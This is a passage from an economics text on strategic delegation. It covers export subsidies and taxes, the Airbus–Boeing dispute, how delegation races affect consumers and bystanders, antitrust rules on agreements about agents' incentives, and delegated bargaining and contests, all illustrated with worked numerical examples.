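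A firm that sets its quantity and treats its rival's output as fixed overlooks that the rival would cut back if the firm made more. It therefore produces less than is best for its country, and a subsidy corrects this. When firms compete on price instead, a firm that treats its rival's price as fixed charges too little, because the rival would follow a price rise, and the correction is a tax. If the firm predicts its rival's response correctly, the government should neither subsidise nor tax its exports.

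In the earlier example of two brands that compete on price, if both governments act, each taxes exports by about $5.45 a unit. These taxes have the same effect on prices as the owners' dovish contracts. Each exporting country nets $1,666 instead of $1,600, and the gain comes from the higher prices foreign buyers pay.

The firms would still oppose the tax, because it takes about $208 from each and leaves each with $1,458. They would prefer a subsidy. If both governments paid $12 a unit, each firm would earn $1,936, but its country would net only $1,408 after paying for the subsidy. Since firms want subsidies under either kind of competition, a government can't infer from their lobbying which kind they are engaged in.

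To see how much this uncertainty matters, suppose the same two brands could compete either way. One government chooses a policy and the other does nothing. The first row below is the best lone subsidy if firms choose quantities, and the second is the best lone tax if they choose prices (the active country's net gain, in dollars):

| Policy | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
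| Subsidy of 6.43 a unit | 1,736 | 1,573 |
| Tax of 5.36 a unit | 1,710 | 1,607 |
| Neither | 1,728 | 1,600 |

The right policy gains $7 or $8, and the wrong one loses $18 or $27. A cautious government could intervene on a smaller scale, but it would gain little. If it thought quantity competition 60 per cent likely, its best policy would be a subsidy of 88 cents a unit, with an expected gain of about 16 cents. The stakes are higher when the products are closer substitutes, as the $50 gain in the quantity example shows. Even then, the government has to know whether the firms compete on quantity or price, which is hard to observe from outside. Asking the firms may not settle this, because real firms often choose both capacity and prices.

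### Entry, foreign owners and the cost of taxes

Even if firms compete on quantity, the case for a subsidy depends on several more assumptions, including that the country has only one exporter. Brander and Spencer note that the incentive to subsidise weakens if there are more domestic firms, because they also compete with each other. In the running example, a country with two exporters facing one foreign firm would already sell 30 units in total, the leader's output, so its best subsidy is zero. With three exporters it would sell 36, and its best policy would be an export tax.

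Free entry, where anyone in the subsidising country can set up a new firm, makes matters worse. Firms enter until the last one's revenue, including the subsidy, only just covers its costs. The industry then earns no profit to offset the subsidy, so the country loses everything it pays out. *Profits, Scale Economies, and the Gains from Trade and Industrial Policy* uses restricted entry to analyse the short-run effects of trade policy and free entry to analyse the long-run ones. On that view, a subsidy that shifts profits at first may stop doing so as new firms arrive.

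The model also assumes that the firm's profits stay in the country. If foreigners own half of the firm in the running example, the country gets $200 without a subsidy. With the $15 subsidy, it gets $450, half of the firm's $900, but its taxpayers have paid $450 for the subsidy, so the country gains nothing overall.

Brander and Spencer warn that raising a dollar of government revenue may cost the country much more than a dollar. Taxes discourage work and investment, for instance. In the running example, a lone government gains from a subsidy only if raising a dollar costs less than about $1.33. At a cost of $1.20, the best subsidy falls from $15 to $3.75 and the gain from $50 to $5. This also strengthens the case for an export tax, which brings in revenue that the government would otherwise have to raise elsewhere.

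Brander and Spencer note that the case for helping one industry can also weaken if a country has several that earn high profits abroad. If these industries all need the same scarce engineers, a subsidy to one raises costs in the others, and the country may lose more abroad in another market than it gains in the subsidised one. Brander and Spencer add that any plausible national argument for subsidies may encourage firms to waste resources on lobbying. The $176 that each firm gains in the subsidy race is a good reason to hire lobbyists, who can cite the strategic argument whether or not it applies.

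### Retaliation and the rules against subsidies

An importing country can also respond with a countervailing duty, a tariff on the subsidised goods to offset the subsidy. If the duty matches the $15 subsidy in the running example, the firm goes back to making 20 units. The exporting government pays its firm $300, and the importing government collects the same amount from the firm. The exporting country is left with $100, compared with $400 if it had never offered the subsidy.

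*Capital subsidies countervailing duties (1988)* describes how a country can still benefit from a subsidy if it is small enough and goes towards buying additional capital. This holds even when the importer charges the highest countervailing duty (a tariff on subsidised goods) allowed by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995.

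Exporting governments have a reason to stop each other's subsidies, but a country that only buys the product has little reason to offset them, since its consumers benefit. In Brander and Spencer's three-government example, the importer raises its tariff by only an eighth of any small increase in one exporter's subsidy, and does so to collect more of the exporters' profit.

WTO rules forbid subsidies that depend on exporting. In the model, this is an agreement among principals not to distort their agents' incentives. Each exporting government gives up the chance to lead so that the others will give it up too. The payoffs in the running example are the same as for owners who agree not to delegate, so the same 31 per cent threshold for patience applies if cheating ends the agreement in the next period.

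Brander and Spencer expected such agreements to be unstable and thought GATT's rules would need regular reinforcement. Producing countries have a joint reason to give up subsidies, but each has a reason to cheat. Governments can also disagree about what counts as a subsidy, since they help firms through loans, tax breaks and research grants as well as payments on each unit exported.

The ban on export subsidies makes most sense when exporters compete on quantity. If they compete on price, neither government has a strategic reason to subsidise, and an agreement that also banned export taxes would deprive both governments of the gains from taxing. WTO rules generally leave members free to tax exports. In the model, the rules therefore stop exporting countries from harming themselves with subsidies but let them use taxes to raise prices for foreign buyers.

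Stock prices offer some evidence on who benefits from export subsidies. Desai and Hines (2004), in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies*, studied the day in November 1997 when the European Union announced that it would challenge an American export subsidy at the WTO. American exporters' share prices fell sharply. They fell most for firms whose tax situations made the subsidy especially valuable, and also fell markedly for exporters with high profit margins. Desai and Hines consider the result for high-margin exporters consistent with strategic trade models, in which subsidies help firms that earn more than a competitive return.

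The fall in share prices shows that investors expected the end of the subsidy to hurt the firms, but not that the United States gained from paying it. In the examples above, a subsidised firm gains under both kinds of competition, even when its country loses. To measure the national gain, one would also need to know what taxpayers paid, how foreign rivals responded and how much of the subsidy went to foreign buyers.

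Trade economists turned away from this question for some time. In a survey of oligopoly in trade, Head and Spencer explain that as the field grew in the 2000s, its standard tool became models of monopolistic competition, in which many small firms ignore their effect on one another. They argue that economists should again measure how trade policies move profits between countries. Spencer helped create the strategic trade model and so has an interest in its revival, but models of monopolistic competition are poorly suited to large aircraft, which come mostly from two companies.

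### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing resemble Brander and Spencer's two exporters. Each sells to airlines around the world with the support of a powerful government, or several in Airbus's case. But their situation differs from the model in two ways that affect what the model implies.

The producing countries also buy many of the planes. About a third of Airbus's revenue comes from Europe (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). Brander and Spencer show that some subsidy can then benefit the producing countries as a group, because firms with market power sell too little to buyers at home as well as abroad. If the two firms are equal, the best joint subsidy is positive when the producing countries together buy more than half of the combined output. Governments acting separately would still subsidise too much, as long as the countries export anything.

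Much of the aid at issue also pays for developing aircraft rather than for each plane sold. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, offered a strategic explanation for research subsidies before they turned to export subsidies. A government can use research aid to lower its firm's later costs or improve its product, which may lead the rival to produce less. The aid can also get its firm into a market that has room for only one firm.

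Suppose that in the running example each firm must spend $500 on development before it can sell anything. One firm alone would make 30 units and earn $900, a net profit of $400. If both developed the product, each would earn $400 and lose $100 overall. A government that commits slightly more than $100 in aid makes development worthwhile for its firm whatever the rival does. A rival without aid then stays out, and the subsidising country nets $400. If both governments commit the aid, both firms enter and each country loses $100.

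That loss has a different cause from the loss in the per-unit subsidy race. Once one government has visibly committed the aid, the other does better to keep its firm out of the market, so mutual aid isn't an equilibrium. The loss occurs if both governments commit before either can respond to the other, as when Schelling's bargainers commit at the same moment. Which government commits first therefore matters more than how much aid it gives.

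The two sides have tried several times to limit the contest. In 1992 they signed an agreement that allowed some government support for aircraft production. In 2004 the dispute moved to the WTO, with each side accusing the other of illegal support. Both eventually imposed tariffs, on about $11.5 billion of goods in all, by Rogelberg's figures. The EU's list of American goods included wheat and beet pulp pellets, according to Gafta's *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a notice to grain traders, so the tariffs also affected farmers who had nothing to do with aircraft.

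The EU adopted its tariffs in November 2020, sixteen years after the dispute began. A long delay makes cheating much more attractive. If a government in the running example could collect the cheater's $450 every year for sixteen years before the agreement collapsed, it would cheat unless it valued each year's payoff at about 93 per cent or more of the previous year's, so discounting the future by 8 per cent a year would be enough to make it cheat.

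In June 2021 the two sides agreed a truce. The Office of the US Trade Representative's notice *Suspension of Action* (2021) suspended the American tariffs on EU goods for five years from 11 July 2021, and the EU suspended its own for the same period. Under the deal, both sides also promised that any financing for developing or producing large civil aircraft would be on market terms, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). This is close to a promise not to distort, because a firm that borrows on market terms faces the same cost of capital as it would without government involvement.

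The five years ended in July 2026 without a new joint agreement. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) continued the EU's suspension from 11 July with no end date. One reason the Commission gave was that the United States had not reimposed its own tariffs, and it kept the right to review the decision. The truce now depends more on each side's restraint than on a fixed term. Separately, Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces Negotiations Based on Section 232* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered officials in July to keep negotiating agreements with trading partners, after the US Commerce Secretary found that imports of aircraft and engines threaten American national security.

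A loan to Airbus soon led to a dispute over the truce. In June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, committed €3 billion to Airbus for research and development and signed the first €1 billion, according to EIB (2026). In July Boeing asked the US government to press for details. On 26 October Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that his office still had no details and that the loan risked violating the truce. The EU replied that the loan complied with the 2021 deal and said it would provide the necessary information. It described the money as support for a broad research program in commercial aviation, defence and security, not as launch aid for a particular aircraft.

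The loan's compliance with the truce depends largely on whether a commercial lender would have offered the same terms, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the terms. In the strategic model, a government has no reason to hide a subsidy, because the foreign firm will cut back only if it knows about the subsidy. But a government may also support a manufacturer to protect jobs or defence capacity, and neither aim requires the rival to know the terms. Marc Busch, a professor of international business diplomacy, told Rogelberg that Airbus's 135,000 European jobs would make the EU quick to defend its support. The dispute is therefore better evidence that governments find it hard to stop subsidising than that they subsidise for strategic reasons. As of late October 2026, neither side had reimposed its tariffs.

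## What the race does to consumers and bystanders

When two governments subsidised their exporters, both countries lost and foreign buyers got more goods at a lower price. Firms' customers benefit in the same way when owners race to distort their managers' incentives. "All lose" has so far meant that all the principals lose. Customers and people who live downwind of the factories are not principals, so a race that hurts every principal can still be good for society as a whole.

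### What buyers gain

Economists measure buyers' gains by consumer surplus, the total difference between the most buyers would have paid for each unit and what they paid. In the running quantity example (a price of $100 minus total output, and a unit cost of $40), the firms sell 40 units at $60 each under direct play. The keenest buyer would have paid almost $100 and so gains almost $40, while the buyer of the fortieth unit would have paid at most $60 and gains nothing. The average gain is $20 per unit, so consumer surplus is $800.

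If both owners distort, buyers get 48 units at $52 and their surplus rises to $1,152. The table compares this with a cartel and with a market in which the price equals cost (all amounts in dollars, for both firms together):

| | Units | Price | Consumer surplus | Joint profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 30 | 70 | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Direct play | 40 | 60 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
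| Both owners distort | 48 | 52 | 1,152 | 576 | 1,728 |
| Price equals cost | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

Most of what buyers gain comes straight out of the owners' pockets. They pay $8 less for each of the 40 units they were already buying, which moves $320 from owners to buyers and leaves the total unchanged. The total rises by $128 because of the eight extra units, which are worth $56 each to buyers on average and cost $40 to make. (Adding the columns together counts a dollar as equally valuable whoever gets it. Anyone who cares more about buyers than about shareholders will like the race even more.)

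When firms compete on price, delegation benefits the owners and hurts their customers. In the two-brand example, consumer surplus and joint profit are each $3,200 when the owners set prices themselves. When both owners choose managers who are reluctant to cut prices, the price rises from $80 to $83.64. Consumer surplus falls to about $2,916 and joint profit rises to about $3,332, so buyers lose more than twice what the owners gain, and the total falls by about $152.

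Buyers' gains from the quantity race also depend on both firms staying in business. Suppose each firm in the running example has to spend $300 a period to keep operating. Both can afford this when they earn $400 each under direct play, but not when they earn $288 each in the race, so one of them eventually closes. The survivor then has a monopoly and charges $70, which leaves buyers with a surplus of $450, less than the $800 they had before the race. Society as a whole is still $50 better off than under direct play, because it pays for one firm's upkeep instead of two.

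### Moving production to the cheaper firm

The race has a second benefit if one firm has lower costs than the other. Fershtman and Judd found that production shifts towards the low-cost firm, so the industry makes its goods more cheaply.

In the earlier example with unit costs of $40 and $55, the efficient firm's output rises from 25 units to 36 when both owners distort their agents' incentives, and the other firm's output falls from 10 to 6. Total surplus rises from $1,337.50 to $1,548. About $150 of this gain comes from making seven more units, and the other $60 comes from moving four units to a firm that makes each of them for $15 less.

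This assumes that the firm's low costs are real savings. If its costs are low because it dumps its waste in a river, the race moves production to the dirtier firm. If only the cheaper firm pollutes, it makes 11 more units in the race, which lowers the total if each unit it makes causes more than about $19 of damage.

### Bystanders

Suppose now that both firms in the running example have a unit cost of $40, and that each unit does h dollars of harm to people who neither make nor buy it. The quantity race adds eight units and $128 of surplus, so it lowers total welfare if the added harm, 8h, is more than $128. This happens when h is greater than $16.

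The $16 is the average amount by which the price exceeds the production cost over the eight extra units, since that margin falls from $20 to $12 as output grows. With n equal firms, the threshold is halfway between the margin under direct play and the margin in the race:

h* = ½[(a − c)/(n + 1) + (a − c)/(n² + 1)].

The gain from extra output is cancelled if each extra unit does $10.50 of harm to bystanders when this market has three firms, or about $3 when it has ten. The threshold is lower with more firms because the price is already close to cost, so an extra unit is worth little more to buyers than it costs to make.

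The same reasoning can make the price race good for society. The race cuts output by about 3.6 units, each worth about $42 more to buyers than it costs to make. If each unit does more than $42 of harm to outsiders, society gains overall when the owners soften competition, although buyers are still worse off.

The threshold assumes that firms don't pay for the harm they do. Suppose the harm in the quantity example is $20 a unit. Without a tax, the race costs society $32. If the government taxes each unit by $20, the firms make about 27 units under direct play and 32 in the race. The best output for society is 40, so the race now benefits society by about $57. If firms pay in full for the harm, a race between quantity-setting firms like these is good for society however harmful the product is, as long as it is still worth making.

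### Contests that produce nothing to buy

The race helps buyers only if the principals are competing to sell something. Rivals can also compete for a fixed prize, for example by lobbying for a licence that only one of them can have, and spending more to win it doesn't give anyone a cheaper product.

In a standard model of such contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose three firms compete for a licence worth $900 to each of them. If the owners do their own lobbying, each spends $200 for a one-in-three chance and expects to gain $100. If they hire lobbyists and set the lobbyists' incentives strategically, each owner wants a lobbyist who treats a dollar of spending as if it cost about 83 cents. Each side then spends $240 and expects to gain only $60. The owners are $120 worse off in total than if they had lobbied themselves, and one of the three still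 gets the licence.

Whether society loses the same $120 depends on where the money goes. Lobbyists' fees pay for the time of skilled people who could have done something useful instead. If the government auctioned the licence, taxpayers would gain whatever the owners lost through higher bids. Some contests also destroy part of the prize, as when tough delegates fail to reach a deal that both sides wanted.

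But a wasteful contest doesn't always lead to a delegation race. In this model, two evenly matched firms each spend $225 on lobbying and expect to gain $225. A small change in one firm's spending has almost no effect on the other's best reply, so the slope r in the sign rule is zero. Neither owner has a reason to distort its agent, so delegation doesn't add to the waste from lobbying.

### Agreements to keep agents mild

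Owners caught in the quantity race would like to agree to stop. In the running example, a promise to use only loyal managers would be worth $224 to the two owners and would cost their customers $352. If the owners also agreed to penalise sales, they could reach the cartel outcome, which is worth $324 more to them than the race and costs buyers $702. Because the owners would gain at their customers' expense, either agreement would look like a cartel to a competition authority.

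Sellers have already been penalised for agreeing on how their agents, in these cases pricing software, should behave. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and set up software to carry out the agreement. The authority calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal". One of the sellers, Trod, paid a fine of £163,371, according to the law firm Bristows. In a related American case, David Topkins paid $20,000 after prosecutors alleged an agreement with competitors to adopt pricing algorithms. Both cases involved agreements on prices as well as software, so neither shows how a court would treat owners who agreed only on their agents' incentives and let the agents set prices.

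Owners who agreed on their managers' bonuses could also break separate rules that protect workers. The law firm McGuireWoods explains that, under American guidelines from January 2025, employers who agree to fix wages, other compensation or terms of employment can face felony charges, and that such an agreement is illegal even if it does no harm. A pact against sales bonuses might count as such an agreement even if it left managers' total pay unchanged.

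The law does much less to restrict an owner who chooses a mild agent without talking to anyone. Owners do this in the price race, and customers lose about $284 even though no two owners have agreed on anything. The CMA discusses a close parallel, in which firms use algorithms that react predictably to market events and so soften competition. Britain's ban on anti-competitive agreements applies to this only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice" between the firms. The CMA can also open a market investigation, which may let it remedy the problem without proving that the firms had any understanding.

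The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaborations among competitors because, the FTC said, they no longer gave reliable guidance. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the FTC listed algorithmic pricing as a possible topic.

### Paying an agent for the rival's profit

A contract that rewards a manager for a rival's profit raises the same question about agreement. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), about the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. In 1940 the papers kept separate newsrooms but handed the rest of their business to a company they owned jointly. It set advertising and subscription rates for both and divided the pooled profits in a fixed ratio. Their combined profit before tax rose from $27,531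 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964. The court held that pooling profits this way "at least reduces incentives to compete" and breaks the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. (The papers were also fixing prices, so the rise in profit doesn't show what the pooling did by itself.)

Two owners who pool their profits and split them equally have the same aim as a cartel. A manager whose pay includes a third of a point for each point of the rival's profit has a weaker version of that aim. But the newspapers had made a deal with each other, while an owner who writes such a contract alone has a deal only with the manager. The precedent would clearly put owners at legal risk if they promised each other to use these contracts, but it is much less clear that it applies to an owner who adopts one independently.

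An authority might be able to find such contracts easily. Delbono and Lambertini point out that large corporations generally have to disclose how they pay their managers, so a positive weight on the rival's profit could reveal the owners' intentions. They also suggest watching for firms that leave capacity idle or dismantle it, because managers who hold back output don't need all their capacity.

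Some evidence suggests that owners respond to the risk of being caught colluding. *Motivating Collusion* (Ha, Ma and Žaldokas, 2022) examines American firms near several regional Justice Department offices that the government decided in 2013 to close, which weakened antitrust enforcement in those areas. The firms made executives' pay more sensitive to the performance of local rivals, which is what owners would do if they wanted managers to collude. The closures make this evidence more convincing than a comparison of firms that use such contracts with firms that don't, but it doesn't show that the firms went on to charge more.

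### When the agreement is meant to protect bystanders

Rivals sometimes defend an agreement to hold back by saying that their competition endangers other people. They could be right if the outside harm is above the threshold. In the quantity example with a harm of $20 a unit, total welfare rises by $32 if both owners promise to keep loyal managers. But their customers lose $352 and so have good reason to sue.

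A current American lawsuit involves a similar conflict, though over how fast companies develop AI rather than what objectives they give their agents. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down together for safety, and the leaders of three rivals publicly agreed. Paying subscribers sued within a week, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they dispute the safety argument for doing so together. Their lead lawyer says it "could kill us all" to leave safety to private agreements between these companies.

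FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

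The running example gives some support to Ferguson's suspicion. The two owners gain $224 from a pact whether each unit does $20 of harm to bystanders or none. Their wish for a pact is therefore no evidence that the harm is large or small, and someone other than the owners has to estimate it.

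## Tough delegates in bargaining and conflict

Two negotiators who are too stubborn can lose a deal that both sides wanted, usually with no benefit to anyone. Overproduction by two managers also reduces the owners' profit, but it gives their customers cheaper goods.

Suppose two principals have $100 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. Each sends an agent with binding orders to reject any share below a set minimum. If the two minimums add up to less than $100, each side gets its minimum plus half of what is left.

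If one principal's minimum is $70, the other does best with $30. A minimum of $31 would prevent a deal, and a minimum of $20 would bring in only $25. The same reasoning applies to any other split, so every pair of minimums that adds up to $100 is an equilibrium, whether $50 and $50 or $99 and $1. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, credit this result to John Nash's 1953 work.

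Each principal's best minimum falls by a dollar when the other's rises by a dollar, so the reaction functions have a slope of exactly −1. The proof of the sign rule doesn't cover this case. The two reaction functions coincide instead of crossing at one point, so the theory doesn't determine who gets what.

The model predicts that the $100 gets divided, with one exception. If both principals insist on the whole $100, there is no deal, and neither gains by relenting alone because the other would still take everything. But a principal who thought the other might settle for slightly less would also relent, so this equilibrium is implausible. Tough orders alone therefore don't explain why deals fail.

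### Why deals break down

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models Schelling's worry about simultaneous commitments. Two bargainers state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much they would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then decides whether to back down. If neither does, there is no deal.

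Crawford showed that disagreement can happen in this model. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), he also showed that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when bargainers are unlikely to lose much by backing down. This seems backwards, since bargainers who can usually back down should be fairly likely to agree.

A simplified example shows why they aren't. Each principal either leaves its agent free or orders the agent to hold out for $70. An order sticks with probability q. Otherwise the agent can drop it at no cost and is as free as if there had been no order. Two free agents split the money equally, an agent whose order has stuck gets $70 from a free one, and two agents whose orders have stuck get nothing. The principals then expect the following amounts (in dollars):

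| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives an order | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Only the first gives an order | 56 / 44 | 60 / 40 | 70 / 30 |
| Both give orders | 45.50 / 45.50 | 37.50 / 37.50 | 0 / 0 |

When q is 0.3, giving the order is the better choice whatever the other principal does. A principal who gives it expects $56 instead of $50 if the other agent is free, and $45.50 instead of $44 if the other agent also has an order. Both principals therefore give orders, 9 per cent of deals fail, and each principal expects $4.50 less than if both agents were free. Each finds the gamble attractive because the other side's order will probably fail.

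Matching the other principal's order becomes more dangerous as orders become more reliable, and the pattern changes once q is above 0.4. When q is 0.5, a principal who expects the other to give an order does better to leave its own agent free, which yields $40 instead of $37.50.

The argument depends on uncertainty. Chlaß and Miettinen note that in later models where both sides know what each would lose by backing down, bargainers reach an efficient deal, and commitments typically affect only how they split the gains.

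### Hawks and doves

When orders are reliable, the game becomes one that theorists call hawk-dove. Two sides want a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for all of it. A dove shares with another dove but gives way to a hawk. A fight costs 6 in total, so two evenly matched hawks each expect half the prize minus half the cost, or 2 − 3 = −1 (the principal's own payoff comes first):

| | Rival sends a hawk | Rival sends a dove |
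|---|---|---|
| **Principal sends a hawk** | −1 / −1 | 4 / 0 |
| **Principal sends a dove** | 0 / 4 | 2 / 2 |

Suppose that principals who met in person would share the prize, because neither would go through with a fight whose losses exceeded the prize's value. Each then gets 2 from playing directly.

If the principals choose agents at the same time and nothing distinguishes them, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each sends a hawk with the same probability p. Sending a hawk gives an expected payoff of −p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 5p, and sending a dove gives 2(1 − p). A principal will randomize only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 2/3. Each principal then expects about 0.67, a third of what direct play would give, and the agents fight with probability 4/9.

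In the owners' dilemma over sales bonuses, each owner gained by distorting its manager's incentives whatever the rival did. Here, a principal gains by sending a hawk only if the rival sends a dove. Against a hawk, a principal gets 0 by sending a dove and loses 1 by sending a hawk. If both send hawks, each would regret its choice on seeing the other's, so two hawks are not an equilibrium or, by the strict definition, a trap.

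In a prisoner's dilemma, a principal gains nothing by announcing a hawk early, because the rival would send one anyway. But in hawk-dove, the first principal to send a hawk that the rival can see gets the whole 4, so both sides have a reason to hurry. If both commit to hawks before seeing the other's choice, they fight. The two governments that both committed development aid to aircraft makers faced a similar problem.

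The game turns into a prisoner's dilemma if fighting is cheap. If a fight costs only 2 in total, two hawks get 1 each, which is better than the 0 a dove would get, so both principals always send hawks. The expected payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium depend on the cost of a fight in a way that may be surprising:

| Total cost of a fight | Chance that a principal sends a hawk | Chance of a fight | Expected payoff |
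|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 67% | 44% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 20% | 4% | 1.60 |

Principals do worst when the harm from a fight is about equal to the value of the prize, because they still fight and lose everything by it. Beyond that point, greater harm leaves them better off by making them more careful. The last row may be unreliable, though, because it assumes that people choose hawks in exactly the right proportion, and a small excess of hawks does a lot of damage when the harm from each fight is 20.

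Real negotiators can also be moderately tough. In Rasmusen (2020), *Back to Bargaining Basics*, each side chooses a level of toughness, and more toughness always makes a breakdown more likely. These assumptions give the game a single equilibrium with an equal split, unlike the game of fixed minimums.

An equal split can still be a bad result. Suppose each side's share of $100 is proportional to its toughness, and the chance of a breakdown is proportional to the two sides' combined toughness. Both sides then become tougher until half of all deals fail, and each expects $25. If the chance of a breakdown instead rises with the square of their combined toughness, a little toughness is nearly harmless, but a third of deals still fail.

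Rasmusen also finds that a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share. A cautious principal may therefore want to send someone bolder.

### Choosing a lawyer

A cautious principal can gain by sending a bolder agent. Suppose one of the principals dividing the $100 is indifferent to risk, while the other is so cautious that $100 is worth only twice as much to them as $25. Economists often predict deals with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing. Here it gives the cautious principal $33 and the other $67. If the cautious principal sends an agent who is indifferent to risk, the split becomes 50–50.

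Crawford and Hal Varian had studied the temptation to misstate one's preferences in 1979. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, summarises their result, which is that in this kind of bargaining it is best to appear indifferent to risk whatever the other side does. When both sides do it, the cautious one gains what the bolder one loses. If they are equally cautious, both get $50 with or without the pretence, so this race costs them nothing. (The result assumes that nobody can pose as a gambler who enjoys risk. Dallas Burtraw found in 1992 that a wider choice of preferences leads to many equilibria.)

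Delegation does more harm when there are two things to divide, such as a couple's savings and their land. In the main case Jones (1989) studies in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, both parties choose negotiators unlike themselves unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain at the other's expense, but often both end up worse off.

Segendorff points out that two principals can never both gain by sending agents to bargain for them. If the principals represent themselves, the Nash solution gives them an efficient deal, so no other deal is better for both. Agents whose tastes differ from their principals' reach a deal that is efficient for the agents but may not be for the principals. For example, one principal may end up with land that both principals would rather have swapped for some of the other's savings. Both principals can therefore be worse off than if they had negotiated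 in person, even when the agents reach a deal without conflict.

### Who decides if talks fail

Segendorff's own model is about two countries that negotiate over a shared good such as cleaner air. It shows that the damage depends on how much authority the agents have. Each country divides one unit of resources between the shared good and a private one. The figures in his numerical example fit the payoff

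θ ln(1 − x₁) + x₁ + x₂

for a citizen of country 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the two countries spend on the shared good, and θ measures the citizen's taste for the private one. Left alone, a citizen would choose x₁ = 1 − θ. That ignores the benefit to the other country, so both countries spend too little.

An agent with weak authority can only negotiate. If talks fail, the principals decide what their countries will spend. An agent with strong authority makes that decision too. When both principals have a θ of 0.2, the outcomes are as follows:

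| | Agent's taste for the private good (θ) | Spending on the shared good, per country | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Agents with weak authority | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Agents with strong authority | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Both principals choose agents who care less than they do about the shared good. The harm is modest when authority is weak, and each principal still does better than without talks. This advantage over having no talks holds generally in the model, because a principal can always negotiate in person and so never has to accept less than the payoff from failed talks.

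With strong authority, principals can send a delegate who would do little if talks failed, as in the climate talks described earlier. When both do this, they sign an agreement that leaves them worse off than having no talks. The climate model of Buchholz and colleagues led to a similarly bleak conclusion, but here one can see which institution is responsible.

Principals can choose strong authority despite this drawback. In another essay in the same thesis, Segendorff lets them choose both their agents and how much power to give them. In equilibrium, they choose agents with relatively little interest in the shared good and give them all the power. At least one principal would have been better off if neither had been able to delegate.

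Strong authority works only if the principal can't easily take it back. Segendorff's example is a country in which citizens could overturn a president's decision only through mass protests and a political crisis. In commerce, replacing an agent's orders may take only a phone call. Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, consider a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. The interruption causes a small delay, which is enough to preserve some of the advantage of sending an intermediary. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating, even though patient people mind delay the least.

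The gain shrinks in markets where traders can find each other easily, presumably because a buyer who can switch to another seller has less reason to put up with a difficult agent. The model shows that a tough agent can survive renegotiation, but because only the seller delegates, it doesn't show what happens when two tough agents bargain with each other.

### When delegates fight less

Hiring agents can also make a conflict less expensive. In the lobbying example from the previous section, two evenly matched firms competing for a $900 licence each spent $225 and expected to gain $225. Suppose each firm instead hires a lobbyist who pays the lobbying costs and receives a third of the licence's value if the firm wins. Each lobbyist stands to gain only $300, and so spends $75. Each owner has an even chance of keeping the other $600, and so expects to gain $300. Total spending falls from $450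 to $150.

The owners would choose this fee on their own. If they offer shares s₁ and s₂, the first wins with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂) and expects

900(1 − s₁)s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

A higher share makes the lobbyist try harder but leaves the owner less of the prize. If the rival owner offers a third, the best reply is also a third. The saving would disappear if owners could sell the job to lobbyists for an upfront fee. Owners would then offer the whole prize, and each side would again spend $225.

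Baik and Kim brought delegation into the study of such contests in 1997. In their model, as *Information Acquisition in Rent-seeking Contests with a Common Value* explains, the agent is more able than the principal, so the agent's effort does more to raise the chance of winning. A principal may therefore hire an agent for skill alone, not to influence the rival. Brandauer and Englmaier (2006), in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups*, also found that delegation can reduce the resources that rivals spend.

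### Experiments on bargaining

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, an experimental paper, describes the dominant view of litigation as being that lawyers prolong and escalate conflicts in ways that enrich the profession but not its clients. In principle, lawyers can also reduce conflict. If clients choose their lawyers openly before a case begins, one client can hire a lawyer with a reputation for settling and switch to an aggressive one if the other side doesn't do the same.

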